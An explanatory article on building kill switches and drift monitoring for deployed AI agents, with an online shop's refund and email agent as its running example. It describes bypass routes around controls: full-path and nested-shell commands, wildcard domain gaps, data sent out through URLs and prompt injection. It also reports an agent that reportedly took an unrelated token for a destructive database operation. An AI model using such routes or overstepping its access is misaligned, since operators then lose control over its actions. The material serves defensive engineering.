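# Kill switches and drift monitoring for deployed AI agents

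## What are kill switches and drift, and why do AI agents need both?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools and act on the results. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and update records, and some can spend money or write to strangers without a person approving each step. A kill switch is a control, prepared in advance, that stops an agent or one category of its actions while everything else keeps running. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour from its baseline, a record of its past behaviour. Operators monitor drift to try to catch these changes before customers do.

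### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a function, a command or an outside service. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. One turn of a conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls, and when the user writes back, the whole history goes into the next prompt.

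The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own"; the operator's code sends the email or updates the record. That code is ordinary software that sits between the model's request and its effect, so a kill switch can go there. Tools that the provider hosts are a partial exception. When Anthropic runs a web search on its own servers, the operator usually sees the call only after it has finished.

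Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The model requests the order record, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the prompt. The model then requests a page from the courier's website, a refund of £40, and an email confirming the refund, one after another, and finally writes a reply that ends the turn. That makes four tool calls and five passes through the model. In less routine cases, the agent drafts a reply for a member of staff to check. The agent's actions fall into five categories.

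| Action category | What the shop's agent does | If the action is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading records | Looks up orders, addresses and past complaints | Private data enters a conversation where it does not belong |
| Drafting replies | Writes text that staff check before it goes out | Staff delete the draft |
| Sending email | Writes to customers directly | Nobody can call the message back |
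| Issuing refunds | Pays money back to a customer | The shop has to ask for the money |
| Browsing outside sites | Opens courier and manufacturer pages | The request can carry data out, and the page's text enters the prompt |

An action category groups actions by their effect, regardless of which tool performs them. If the shop has one tool for card refunds and another for store credit, both belong under refunds because both cost the shop money.

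The shop's programmers write the harness, and it changes only when they release a new version. Much of what shapes the agent's behaviour can change without a release. The model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can alter it. Staff may be able to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every request, as easily as a web page. Tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does, can come from outside, and Bolin points out that external tool servers can change their list of tools mid-conversation. Retrieved data, such as order records and web pages, differ from one session to the next. The users also change, for example when a sale brings in first-time buyers. The shop does not see its whole prompt, because OpenAI's server adds its own system message before the operator's tools and instructions.

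Small edits can have large effects. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of them to the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. The bug led to forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. The system prompt line had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

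Changing a model's reasoning setting can also expose drift that was already there. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models, but an operator who turns reasoning down to save money may also change the agent's answers.

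### From feature flags to kill switches

Web engineers have long been able to turn off one function of a running system. The photo site Flickr published an early account of how to do this, *Flipping Out*, in December 2009. Its programmers all worked on one shared version of the code and put it on the live servers several times a day, including half-built features. They kept those features dormant by placing each one inside an if-statement that checked a setting. Changing the setting from false to true launched code that had been on the servers for months. Engineers call such a setting a feature flag, and they can use it to turn a function on or off without releasing new code.

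The same flag can also turn a feature off. Kitchen Soap's *Convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012) reprints a letter that Flickr's departing operations manager sent to executives at Yahoo, Flickr's owner, in late 2009. If a feature such as video began to fail, his team could turn it off and leave the rest of the site up. They had already discussed with the product managers which features mattered most, so the choice was easy when something broke.

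Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, distinguishes flags that last a week or two from the few that stay for years. The long-lived flags include "Kill Switches", which operators use to shut down non-vital functions when a system is under heavy load. One online retailer he advised used such flags to remove extras from its purchasing pages just before a big product launch. Operators flip these flags in a hurry, so a switch that needs a new release is of little use to them. The monitoring company Datadog now sells kill switches as a standard product. Datadog's *Kill Switches* describes the switch as an on/off flag that starts in the "on" position. It advises developers to keep the feature running whenever the software cannot read the flag. This default is sensible for a recommendations panel, but much less obviously so for a feature that issues refunds.

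Flickr's engineers turned off code that was broken or overloaded, but an agent's switch also has to handle changes in the model's behavior. The shop's refund code may correctly pay out what each request specifies, while the model has begun to request refunds that it did not request last week. The switch therefore belongs outside the model, at the point where the harness would run the tool call. Instructing the model in its prompt to stop issuing refunds is not enough, because the model can still output the call.

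### Why yesterday's code may not bring back yesterday's behaviour

The usual remedy for a bad release is to restore the previous version. This works when the release caused the problem. Anthropic, for example, dealt with the Claude Code complaints by reverting two of its changes and fixing the bug. But the shop's code contains only the name of a model, while the provider controls the model itself and the machines that run it.

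In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of several Claude models. One was a routing error. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it began on 5 August by sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so some customers were affected far more than average. Customers could not have fixed the problem by restoring an older release of their own software.

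Providers also change models deliberately. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model. OpenAI's *Changelog* warns that the model behind the name will keep changing, and OpenAI recommends other models for production. An operator can instead request a dated snapshot, a version with its release date in the name, but only while the provider still serves it. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that four dated GPT-5 models would shut down on 10 December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to a retired model fail.

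When a model is retired, requests to it may be redirected to another model instead of failing, which is harder to notice. Databricks, a data platform that offers other companies' models, sometimes does this. Under its *Retired models policy*, if a model's maker gives two weeks' notice of retirement instead of the usual 30 days, Databricks redirects requests to a replacement for another two weeks, provided that the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. During those two weeks, unchanged code that names the retired model gets its answers from the replacement.

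It is harder to establish how much a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint that the model had changed without notice. They worked by hand through a web interface and ran each prompt three to five times, so ordinary randomness could explain the difference. Kaplan cites stronger evidence from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one name that the provider could point at updated versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

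### Data drift, concept drift and behavioural drift

Engineers worried about drift before there were AI agents. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes a model that predicts how much a customer will spend over the years. As customers' habits change, the incoming data stop resembling the training data, and the model's predictions become less reliable. This change in the inputs is called data drift. Google's tool looks for it by measuring the distance between each input's current distribution and a baseline distribution, and sends an alert when the distance passes a threshold.

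Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its correct output. Suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30. A refund request on day 45 reads the same as it did last month, but the correct answer has changed from yes to no. If the agent keeps paying these refunds, its behavior hasn't changed and its refund rate will look normal, so only a check against the new rule will reveal the mistake.

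Behavioural drift is a change in the agent: the same request leads to different actions. (Chishti and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that can break what an application relies on.) *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, has a simple formula for it:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of test requests the operator sends to both the old and new versions of the system, and the numerator is the number of those requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes. An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, abstaining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. If the shop replays 1,000 stored requests in a test copy of its system and the new version chooses a different outcome for 40 of them, *D* is 0.04.

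A high value only identifies requests for someone to inspect, because an update may change outcomes for the better. The formula also misses changes within an outcome, so it counts no change when the new version refunds £400 and the old one refunded £40. Models also vary from one run to the next. Kaplan notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeated runs of the same version gave different results in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so a value of 4% could be due to chance alone. Kaplan's method includes a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model to see how large a difference chance produces.

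The shop never gets the same set of live requests twice, so the effects of different causes are mixed together. If refunds rise from 200 a day to 400, the cause may be a new model or a bad batch of kettles. The general term "drift" covers both, which is useful because an operator may have to act before knowing the cause.

### What each control needs from the other

A kill switch helps only when someone knows to use it. In both of Anthropic's incidents, the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. In 2025, users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late August. If a change raised the shop's refunds from 200 a day to 400 and nobody noticed for three weeks, the shop would pay 4,200 extra refunds even though it had a working switch.

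Monitoring alone can alert the operator to a problem but leaves poor options for responding. Chishti and colleagues write that "detection alone is not governance", because someone still has to decide how much deviation is tolerable and what happens beyond that point. Without a switch for refunds, the shop can let the payments continue, restore old code that may not help, or take the whole agent down and leave 10,000 sessions a day to its staff. The trade publication TechTarget advises companies to define their metrics first, because these set the trigger points for the switch. In one of its examples, a support agent pays refunds outside policy, and the suggested response is to disable the agent. A narrower switch would let the shop's agent keep reading records and drafting replies while staff handled the payments.

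*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter link. When a provider releases a new model version, the operator would suspend the agent at once, discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after it passes a fresh validation. This is reasonable because a baseline from the old model can produce false alarms about the new one or, worse, hide real problems. But the rule takes the whole service offline at every release, and it cannot help with unannounced changes, like the routing error of August 2025.

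The shop could apply the rule only to refunds and email. With refunds switched off, the harness can refuse and log each refund call, so the shop learns how often the new version would have issued a refund. The count will be somewhat inaccurate, because the harness adds the refusal to the prompt and the model may try again.

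## How can one category of agent action be switched off without redeploying?

To stop refunds while the agent keeps working, the shop's harness has to check every tool call just before running it. The place where this check happens is called the enforcement point. The harness identifies the call's action category and looks up that category's current state in a store outside the agent. Depending on the state, it runs the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. Staff can therefore switch refunds off by changing the state in the store, without changing the harness's code.

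### Sorting calls into categories

The simplest way to sort calls is a list that assigns each tool to a category, but this fails when one tool can take actions that belong in different categories. Suppose the shop has a tool called `update_order` that edits any field of an order. Changing the delivery address is a small correction, but changing the status to "refunded" pays the customer. The harness therefore has to check the arguments, which are the values the model supplies with the call. A general tool for web requests raises the same problem, because it can read a courier's page or send an instruction to the payment company.

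Some calls belong to two categories. An email containing a store-credit code, for example, is both an email and a refund. If the codes have a fixed format, the harness can search emails for them and apply the stricter of the two states, so that switching off refunds also stops the agent from emailing codes.

The shop should do this sorting itself, because toolmakers may label their tools badly. Codex relies partly on such labels. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval when an outside tool is labeled "destructive", even if it is also labeled read-only. This rule handles contradictory labels sensibly, but it doesn't cover a refund tool whose maker left off the "destructive" label.

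The harness should also refuse any tool that nobody has assigned to a category yet. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a comparable setting in Codex, a list of approved outside tool servers. Codex enables a server only if its name and its web address or launch command match an entry. If the list exists but is empty, Codex disables every server.

### Four states and one check

If the switch had only "on" and "off" states, the shop would have to choose between automatic refunds and none. Two intermediate states let the agent do part of the work.

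| State | The model requests a £40 refund | The model requests an email to a customer | What the harness tells the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed | The harness pays it at once | The harness sends it at once | Done |
| Approval required | The harness pays it if staff approve | The harness sends it if staff approve | The staff's decision |
| Draft only | The harness saves a proposal, and staff make the payment | The harness saves the text, and staff send it | Saved for staff, not carried out |
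| Off | The harness refuses and logs the call | The harness refuses and logs the call | This kind of action is off |

The agent's own account still makes the payment under "approval required". Under "draft only", a member of staff pays from a staff account, so the shop can remove the agent's ability to pay. Reading records and browsing produce no draft for staff to finish, so the harness treats "draft only" as "off" for those actions.

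AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the engineer Sachin Gupta, describes a similar scale with three levels. The agent recommends an action, prepares it for one-click confirmation, or carries it out alone. Gupta advises starting at the lowest level and allowing fully automatic action one tool at a time. His kill switches are flags separate from this scale, one for the whole agent and one for each tool, so a tool keeps its earlier setting when staff turn it back on. If "off" is a level on the scale, the store must also keep the previous level.

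The check itself is short:

```
function before_tool_call(call):
    categories = classify(call.tool, call.arguments)
    if categories is empty:
        return refuse("This tool is not approved.")

    state = strictest(store.read(c) for c in categories)
    log(call, categories, state)

    if state == ALLOWED:
        return run(call)

    if state == APPROVAL_REQUIRED:
        approved = wait_for_staff(call)
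        state = strictest(store.read(c) for c in categories)
        if approved and state in (ALLOWED, APPROVAL_REQUIRED):
            return run(call)
        return refuse("Staff have not cleared this action.")

    if state == DRAFT_ONLY and can_be_drafted(call):
        save_for_staff(call)
        return "Saved for staff. Not carried out."

    return refuse("This kind of action is off.")
```

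The code reads the state a second time after an approval because staff may take several minutes to decide, and a colleague may have switched refunds off meanwhile. The code also needs a default for when the store does not respond. For refunds, the safe default is to refuse them, the opposite of what Datadog recommends for ordinary web features.

The store can be a database table with five rows, one for each category, or a commercial feature-flag service. AI Engineer names several suitable services. Each row should record who last changed the state and when. The agent must not be able to write to the store, or it could turn its own refunds back on. Codex faces this risk because it edits files on the same computer that holds its settings. In its default mode, it can write to the project it is working on, but OpenAI makes the Codex settings folder inside that project read-only.

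The harness has to read the flag's state before every tool call. A customer's chat may stay open for an hour, and if the harness reads the state only at the start, it will keep paying refunds after staff have switched them off. The same check has to cover any helper agents that the main agent starts. AI Engineer warns that a parent agent can obey every flag while a helper bypasses them by calling the tools directly.

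If the shop pays 200 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, approving them all takes six hours and forty minutes of staff time. That may be fine for a day or two while someone investigates a fault. As a permanent setting, it would take up most of one employee's day, so the shop might prefer to require approval only for refunds above, say, £50.

### Hiding the tool or refusing the call

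The shop could instead remove the refund tool from the list that the harness sends to the model. A model that does not see a tool will rarely request it, which avoids wasted calls. In the middle of a conversation, though, earlier messages may include a refund, and the system prompt may still describe refunds as part of the agent's job. The model might then request the missing tool anyway, or promise a refund the customer won't receive. A call made just before the change will also still reach the harness, so the check before each call has to stay even when the tool is hidden.

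Hiding a tool also changes the prompt, because the list of tools sits near its start, and this makes it harder to tell whether the agent's behaviour has drifted. Many model providers store the processed beginning of a prompt to make later requests cheaper, and they have to process it again if the tool list changes. A refusal leaves the beginning unchanged and adds one message at the end. If the tool were hidden, the shop also couldn't reliably count the refunds that the model would have issued.

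After a refusal, the model may try another tool, because the customer still wants the money. If the card refund fails, for example, it may try store credit. A category switch blocks both tools, because both are filed under refunds. But if the shop has filed its discount-code tool under marketing, the model can still give away money by issuing discount codes.

When an action is switched off, a bare error message may prompt the model to try again. It can help if the refusal tells the model what to do instead, such as "Refunds are off. Tell the customer that staff will reply tomorrow, and do not offer credit." In an AI Engineer storyboard designed by Gupta, an operator turns off email during a conversation. The agent tells the customer that it can't send email at the moment and offers to draft the message for copying. The scene illustrates the intended result, but it doesn't show how often real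 models respond this well.

An administrator who forbids a command can also suggest a substitute. One of OpenAI's sample rules for Codex forbids `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, and gives the reason as "Use git clean -fd instead." That command deletes only files that the project's version-control system does not track.

If refunds will stay off for days, the shop can refuse calls to the refund tool immediately, then hide the tool from new sessions and edit the system prompt to match.

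### What a check before every call costs

Every check delays the agent a little. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured this delay for an open-source system, also called AEGIS, that intercepts tool calls before they run. The system modifies the model provider's client library, which the agent uses to call the model, while the program is running, without changing the agent's own code. When the model's response contains a tool call, AEGIS pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server.

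The server first extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares that text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as commands inserted into a database query. Finally, it tests the call against the operator's policies and returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide, and the agent does nothing else in the meantime. The server gives more weight to the arguments' content than to the tool's name, which makes it harder to get a dangerous call through under a harmless name.

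Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. (The labels on the paper's chart differ slightly, with a median of 8.1.) For the customer with the cracked kettle lid, whose case took four tool calls, the total delay would be about 33 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues put a typical model response at between one and thirty seconds, so the customer would not notice. A server in another building would add more delay, but the total could grow a lot before the customer noticed.

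The accuracy figures are less informative. AEGIS blocked all 48 test attacks, but the authors based those attacks on known techniques, which the 22 patterns also describe. They acknowledge that the system may miss new variants. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that contained an ordinary "or". If the shop's 10,000 daily sessions made four calls each, the same rate would produce 480 false alarms a day, though the shop's calls may look quite different from database queries.

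Scanning for attacks would also do little about the shop's main worry, because a correctly formed £400 refund for an undamaged kettle may contain no suspicious text. An operator could write a policy that caps the amount, but to stop all refunds, the system has to identify the call as a refund and check whether refunds are switched off.

### Other routes to the same effect

AEGIS does not cover calls that bypass the library it modifies. Any check inside the harness has this limit, and it matters most when the agent has a shell, a command line where it can run other programs. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that in Claude Code, an administrator's rule against `curl`, a program that fetches web pages, matches the command as Claude normally writes it but misses the same program when it is run by its full path, `/usr/bin/curl`, or inside a second shell. Anthropic therefore recommends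 restricting network access. Codex has a similar gap on Windows. OpenAI explains that an administrator's rule against reading certain files applies there to Codex's own file tools but not to programs it starts from the shell.

To close a category, the shop has to restrict the agent's network access and credentials (its passwords and access keys) as well as change the harness, because the agent may have another way to take the same action. The shop's agent has no shell, but it has a browser. If the browser can submit forms, the agent could write to a courier through the contact page while email is off. If someone has left the browser logged in to the payment company's website, the agent could issue a refund there. If the shop later lets the agent run code, perhaps to calculate partial refunds, a script could contact the payment company directly.

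| Category | In the harness | At the network | Credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending email | Refuse the email tool | Block mail servers and the email company's sending address | Withdraw the key that can send mail |
| Issuing refunds | Refuse card refunds, store credit and changes of status to "refunded" | Block the payment company, if the agent can do without payment lookups | Replace the key with one that can only look up payments |
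| Browsing outside sites | Refuse the page-opening tool | Block every outside site the agent does not need | Log the browser out of all accounts |
| Reading records | Refuse lookups | Block the order database | Withdraw the database password |

The network controls work through a proxy, a server that forwards outgoing requests and can block them by destination. The proxy applies the same rule whether a request comes from the email tool, the browser or a script. Its weakness is that one destination may serve several purposes. If the payment company handles lookups and refunds at the same web address, blocking that address to stop refunds also stops lookups, so the agent can no longer tell a customer whether a payment went through.

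Restricting an agent's credentials can switch off one category of action. If the key used by a shop's agent does not permit refunds, the payment company will refuse any refund the agent requests, whichever route the request takes. The shop has to give the agent its own keys in advance. If the agent, the staff and the website's checkout all share one key, the shop cannot withdraw it without also cutting off the staff and the checkout.

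Withdrawing a key helps only if the agent can't find another one. AI Engineer recounts an incident at Pocket OS in which a coding agent reportedly took an access token from an unrelated file and used it for a destructive operation on a database. A switch on the agent's own database tool would not have affected that token. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI guards against this by removing secrets from the environment before the agent starts work. On developers' own computers, administrators can forbid Codex to read the files and folders where keys are usually stored, subject to the gap on Windows.

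### How administrators restrict Codex

Developers run Codex on their own computers and can edit its settings there. To switch off a category of action for everyone, a company therefore needs settings that developers can't override, which OpenAI calls requirements. If a developer picks a conflicting value, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the developer. Companies can also set managed defaults, but developers can change those during a session, so they don't work as a kill switch.

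Even a category as simple as web browsing takes several settings:

```
allowed_web_search_modes = []

[features]
browser_use = false
in_app_browser = false
computer_use = false
```

The empty list in the first line leaves "disabled" as the only permitted mode for web search. The other lines remove two browser features and the feature that lets Codex operate the computer's screen. None of these lines affects shell commands, which reach the internet under separate network rules.

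Command rules match the beginning of a shell command. An administrator's rule can forbid the command or require approval for it, but cannot grant permission. Codex combines these rules with the developer's own and applies the most restrictive. One of OpenAI's sample rules requires approval for any command that starts with `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`. These shells can run other commands, so the rule helps with the kind of gap that Anthropic describes for `curl`.

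The network rules list allowed and denied domains, and a denial always overrides an allowance. They cover scripts and any programs those scripts start. But the filter is off by default, and if a developer turns on network access without it, commands can reach any site.

Under OpenAI's matching rules for allow and deny lists, `*.example.com` covers subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself. OpenAI's sample configuration allows `*.example.com` and denies `*.exfil.example.com`, so the denial does not cover `exfil.example.com` itself, and the broader permission lets it through. To block a domain and its subdomains, an administrator has to write two asterisks instead of one. OpenAI also warns that an attacker who controls the system that translates domain names into network addresses may get around the filter, and it advises adding controls at a lower level of the network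 where that is a risk.

OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy it uses for its own staff, which allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI thus applies three of the four states to network destinations.

Codex can also reject some kinds of approval request automatically while still asking a person about others. The setting distinguishes five kinds, including requests to leave the sandbox (the restricted area in which Codex runs commands) and requests from outside tool servers. This is close to switching a category from "approval required" to "off", but the setting sorts requests by where they come from, not by what the action would do. If the shop's email and refund tools both came from outside servers, this setting alone could not reject refunds and keep asking about email.

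A company can also hand approvals to a second AI agent, which OpenAI does internally to interrupt its developers less often. The reviewing agent can approve low-risk actions, and if the review fails or times out, the action does not run. But if staff have decided to stop a whole category of action, a fixed refusal is stronger than a reviewer that can approve exceptions.

### Do running sessions pick up a change?

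New cloud requirements for Codex may not reach every session as soon as an administrator saves them, although OpenAI says they apply "immediately". OpenAI also says that Codex looks for the requirements when a developer starts it, and uses a stored copy if that copy is still valid. A change to the Codex source code, *Add a background job to refresh the requirements local cache*, cut the copy's lifetime from an hour to 30 minutes and added a job that refreshes it every five minutes while Codex is running. The job updates the file on disk, but the change does not replace the rules of a session that is already open. Unless a later version does so, an administrator should assume that an open session keeps its old rules until the developer restarts Codex, and that a new session may start with rules up to half an hour old.

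Companies can also send requirements through Apple's system for managing work computers. In that case, OpenAI tells them to ask users to restart. If Codex cannot fetch the cloud requirements and has no valid stored copy, it runs without them.

Anthropic documents a clearer route for Claude Code, which fetches its settings at startup and every hour after that. Most changes reach open sessions without a restart, but a few, such as a change of model, take effect only at the next launch. If a fetch fails, Claude Code uses its last stored copy. On a computer that has never fetched the settings, it normally runs without them. Administrators can instead prevent Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the settings.

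However, the settings do not reach every session. Anthropic's *Managed settings* lists several exceptions, including Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code but never fetches settings from the company's admin console. By default, an administrator can apply settings to Cowork through a policy file on the user's computer, but Claude Code cannot read that file if the company runs Cowork in a full virtual machine. A switch in the admin console would not affect any of these sessions.

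An hourly update is reasonable for company policy but slow for an emergency, since the shop's agent starts about 417 sessions in an hour. The shop can avoid this wait because it runs the harness on its own servers and can check the category's state in the store before each call. A company that uses Codex could build something similar with hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work. OpenAI's sample requirements include a hook that runs a script before every shell command. If that script looked up the category's state each time, a change should reach even sessions that still have old settings, though the company has to install the script on every computer itself.

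### Fixed limits and lost usefulness

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, also argues for keeping the controls outside the model. Its main concern is prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from its operator. Methods for detecting these attacks are still immature, so the Forum recommends fixed limits on tools and actions, set outside the model's reasoning where no text in the prompt can change them. An injected instruction does little damage if the agent has few permissions, but it could leak data or alter systems if the agent has many.

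The Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent can make it less useful, and that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well. For example, switching off refunds denies them to the customer with the cracked kettle lid as well as to the customer who is lying. The Forum suggests adding classifiers, which are models trained to recognise attacks. They can let ordinary requests through but will sometimes be wrong.

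Human approval is another compromise, but the Forum has doubts about it too, because people who face too many requests may approve them without reading them, which gives an illusion of oversight. The shop's staff might check the first ten refunds of the day carefully but barely look at the last fifty.

The Forum discusses a proposal to prevent any agent from having three abilities at once: reading private data, taking in untrusted content, and communicating with the outside world. The shop's agent has all three. Switching off email would not break the combination, because a request to a website can also carry customer data in its URL. The shop would have to switch off browsing as well, and the agent could then no longer check where a parcel is. The harness could instead let the agent email only the address on the customer's order and open only the courier and manufacturer sites on a list.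 The agent could still handle the kettle complaint from start to finish, and an attacker would have far fewer places to send the data.

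## How quickly and completely does a switch take effect, and how can it fail?

After the shop's staff switch off email, a few more messages will go out, and the switch doesn't undo those already sent. The stopping delay is the time from the first bad action to the last. During that time, someone has to notice the fault and decide to act, the switch's new state has to reach every running copy of the harness, and work already under way has to finish.

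### How many emails get out

Suppose the shop's agent normally sends 6,000 emails a day, or about 4.2 a minute. After an edit to the system prompt, it starts writing to customers at every step of a case and sends ten times as many. The number of emails that go out before the agent stops is

$$N = r \times k \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{propagate}} + t_{\text{finish}})$$

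Here *r* is the normal rate per minute, *k* is the factor by which the fault multiplies it, and the four times are in minutes.

| Part of the delay | What happens | Slow case | Fast case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | An alarm or a complaint reveals the fault | 10 min | 1 min |
| Decision | The person on duty looks into it and switches email off | 5 min | 0 min |
| Propagation | Every copy of the harness picks up the new state | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
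| Work under way | Emails that have already passed the check go out | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total delay | | 16.5 min | 2.5 min |
| Emails sent | | about 690 | about 100 |

The fast case assumes that an alarm goes off within a minute and automatically switches email off. In the slow case, about 70 of the 690 emails would have gone out anyway.

Propagation takes only half a minute here, so cutting it to zero would prevent about 20 emails, while cutting detection from ten minutes to five would prevent about 210. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a similar point about a commercial kill switch, saying "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." Propagation would matter more if the shop's harness fetched its settings once an hour, as Claude Code does, because up to 2,500 more emails could go out.

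Ten minutes is a plausible detection time only because a tenfold jump is obvious. A fault that raised the number of emails by 10% would look like a busy day, but it would add 600 unwanted emails in 24 hours, roughly as many as the tenfold fault adds in 16.5 minutes.

### Work that outlasts the switch

The one minute allowed for work under way is a guess and could be far too low. When the model requests an email, the harness may queue it for a separate program to send. If the harness checks the switch only when it adds an email to the queue, everything already queued will still go out. A backlog of 500 emails would bring the slow case to almost 1,200. To prevent this, the sending program has to check the switch again just before sending each message.

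Retries cause a similar problem. If the mail company's servers are briefly unavailable, the sending program keeps retrying, perhaps for several hours, so an email that failed to send before the switch was used may still go out afterward. Once the sending program starts blocking email, the blocked messages accumulate. When staff turn email back on, these messages all go out at once, including the bad ones unless someone has deleted them.

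The agent may also have started helper agents, for example to write to several couriers about lost parcels. Ending the main session does not end a helper that runs as a separate program. The harness needs a record of which session started each helper so that it can find and stop them all.

Propagation can take half a minute because each of the shop's servers keeps its own copy of the five category states and refreshes it every 30 seconds. Reading a local copy is faster than asking the central store before every call. A server that loses contact with the store could keep using an old copy for hours, so each copy needs an expiry time.

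Once the payment company has accepted a refund instruction, the shop's switch has no effect on it, although the company may let the shop cancel it before the money moves. If the connection drops after the harness sends the instruction but before a reply arrives, the harness can't determine whether the customer got the money, and a second attempt could pay them twice. Many payment companies accept a unique reference with each instruction, which lets them recognise a repeat and ignore it.

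### Tokens that are still valid

Okta, a company that manages sign-ins for other businesses, sells a product that gives each AI agent its own identity. Before using a service, an agent obtains an access token from Okta. The token is signed text that lists what its holder may do and when the permission ends. The agent presents it with each request.

According to Okta's support article on its kill switch, administrators have to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, its linked application, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Disabling the authorization server could also cut off other software that gets tokens from it. Deactivating only the agent's record achieves less because the agent's credentials and sign-on settings stay as they were, as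 Okta notes in its guide to agent statuses.

A revoked token can keep working because the service that receives it often checks it locally, reading the signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting Okta. A reply on Okta's developer forum, in *Am I revoking my access tokens correctly?*, points out that such a service cannot detect the revocation. Another thread, *Inactive token still works*, adds that Okta's own token verification libraries also check locally, to avoid a network call.

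The first thread contains two remedies. The service can check each token with Okta, which adds a network call and makes the service depend on Okta being reachable. Or the tokens can expire quickly, for example after five minutes, so that revoking them may not be necessary. If the shop relied on tokens alone to stop the tenfold email fault, one-hour tokens would let through up to 2,500 more emails, and five-minute tokens about 210.

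Okta has been less careful in its marketing than in its support pages. In a March 2026 press release, it said it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strayed from its task. A month later, the product datasheet (Okta, 2026) still advertised an "instant kill switch" but claimed only that it prevents new token requests and future authorizations, which matches the support article. According to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*, a switch that revokes active tokens and ends sessions when someone deactivates the agent was still only planned in September. A buyer should rely on the support article and test how long an old token keeps working.

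Two other Okta features come closer to what the shop needs. Administrators can deactivate a single connection between an agent and a resource, so the shop could cut the agent off from payments without affecting its other connections. It should test what happens to tokens the agent already holds. Okta also offers a gateway, a server that the agent's tool calls pass through. The gateway holds the credentials, so the agent has no token to keep using, and a refusal at the gateway can take effect at the next call. Like the check in the shop's harness, the gateway misses calls that take another route.

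### What CrowdStrike's switch stops

On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched the AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, its software for monitoring agents on a company's computers. An administrator can use the switch to stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. The software records each action.

CrowdStrike's press release says that the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a checkpoint for traffic between a company's agents and the models and tools they use, and the endpoint is the computer on which the agent runs. The release opens by promising that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", but DQ Channels, a trade publication, reports that termination on the endpoint is still only planned. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that the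 gateway itself was in "pre-beta", with general release due the following quarter.

If an agent works on someone's computer and its requests to the model go through a gateway, blocking them there should halt the agent's loop, because the harness gets no further instructions. But a script the agent has already started may not need the model or the network, and it could keep deleting local files until someone stops it on that computer.

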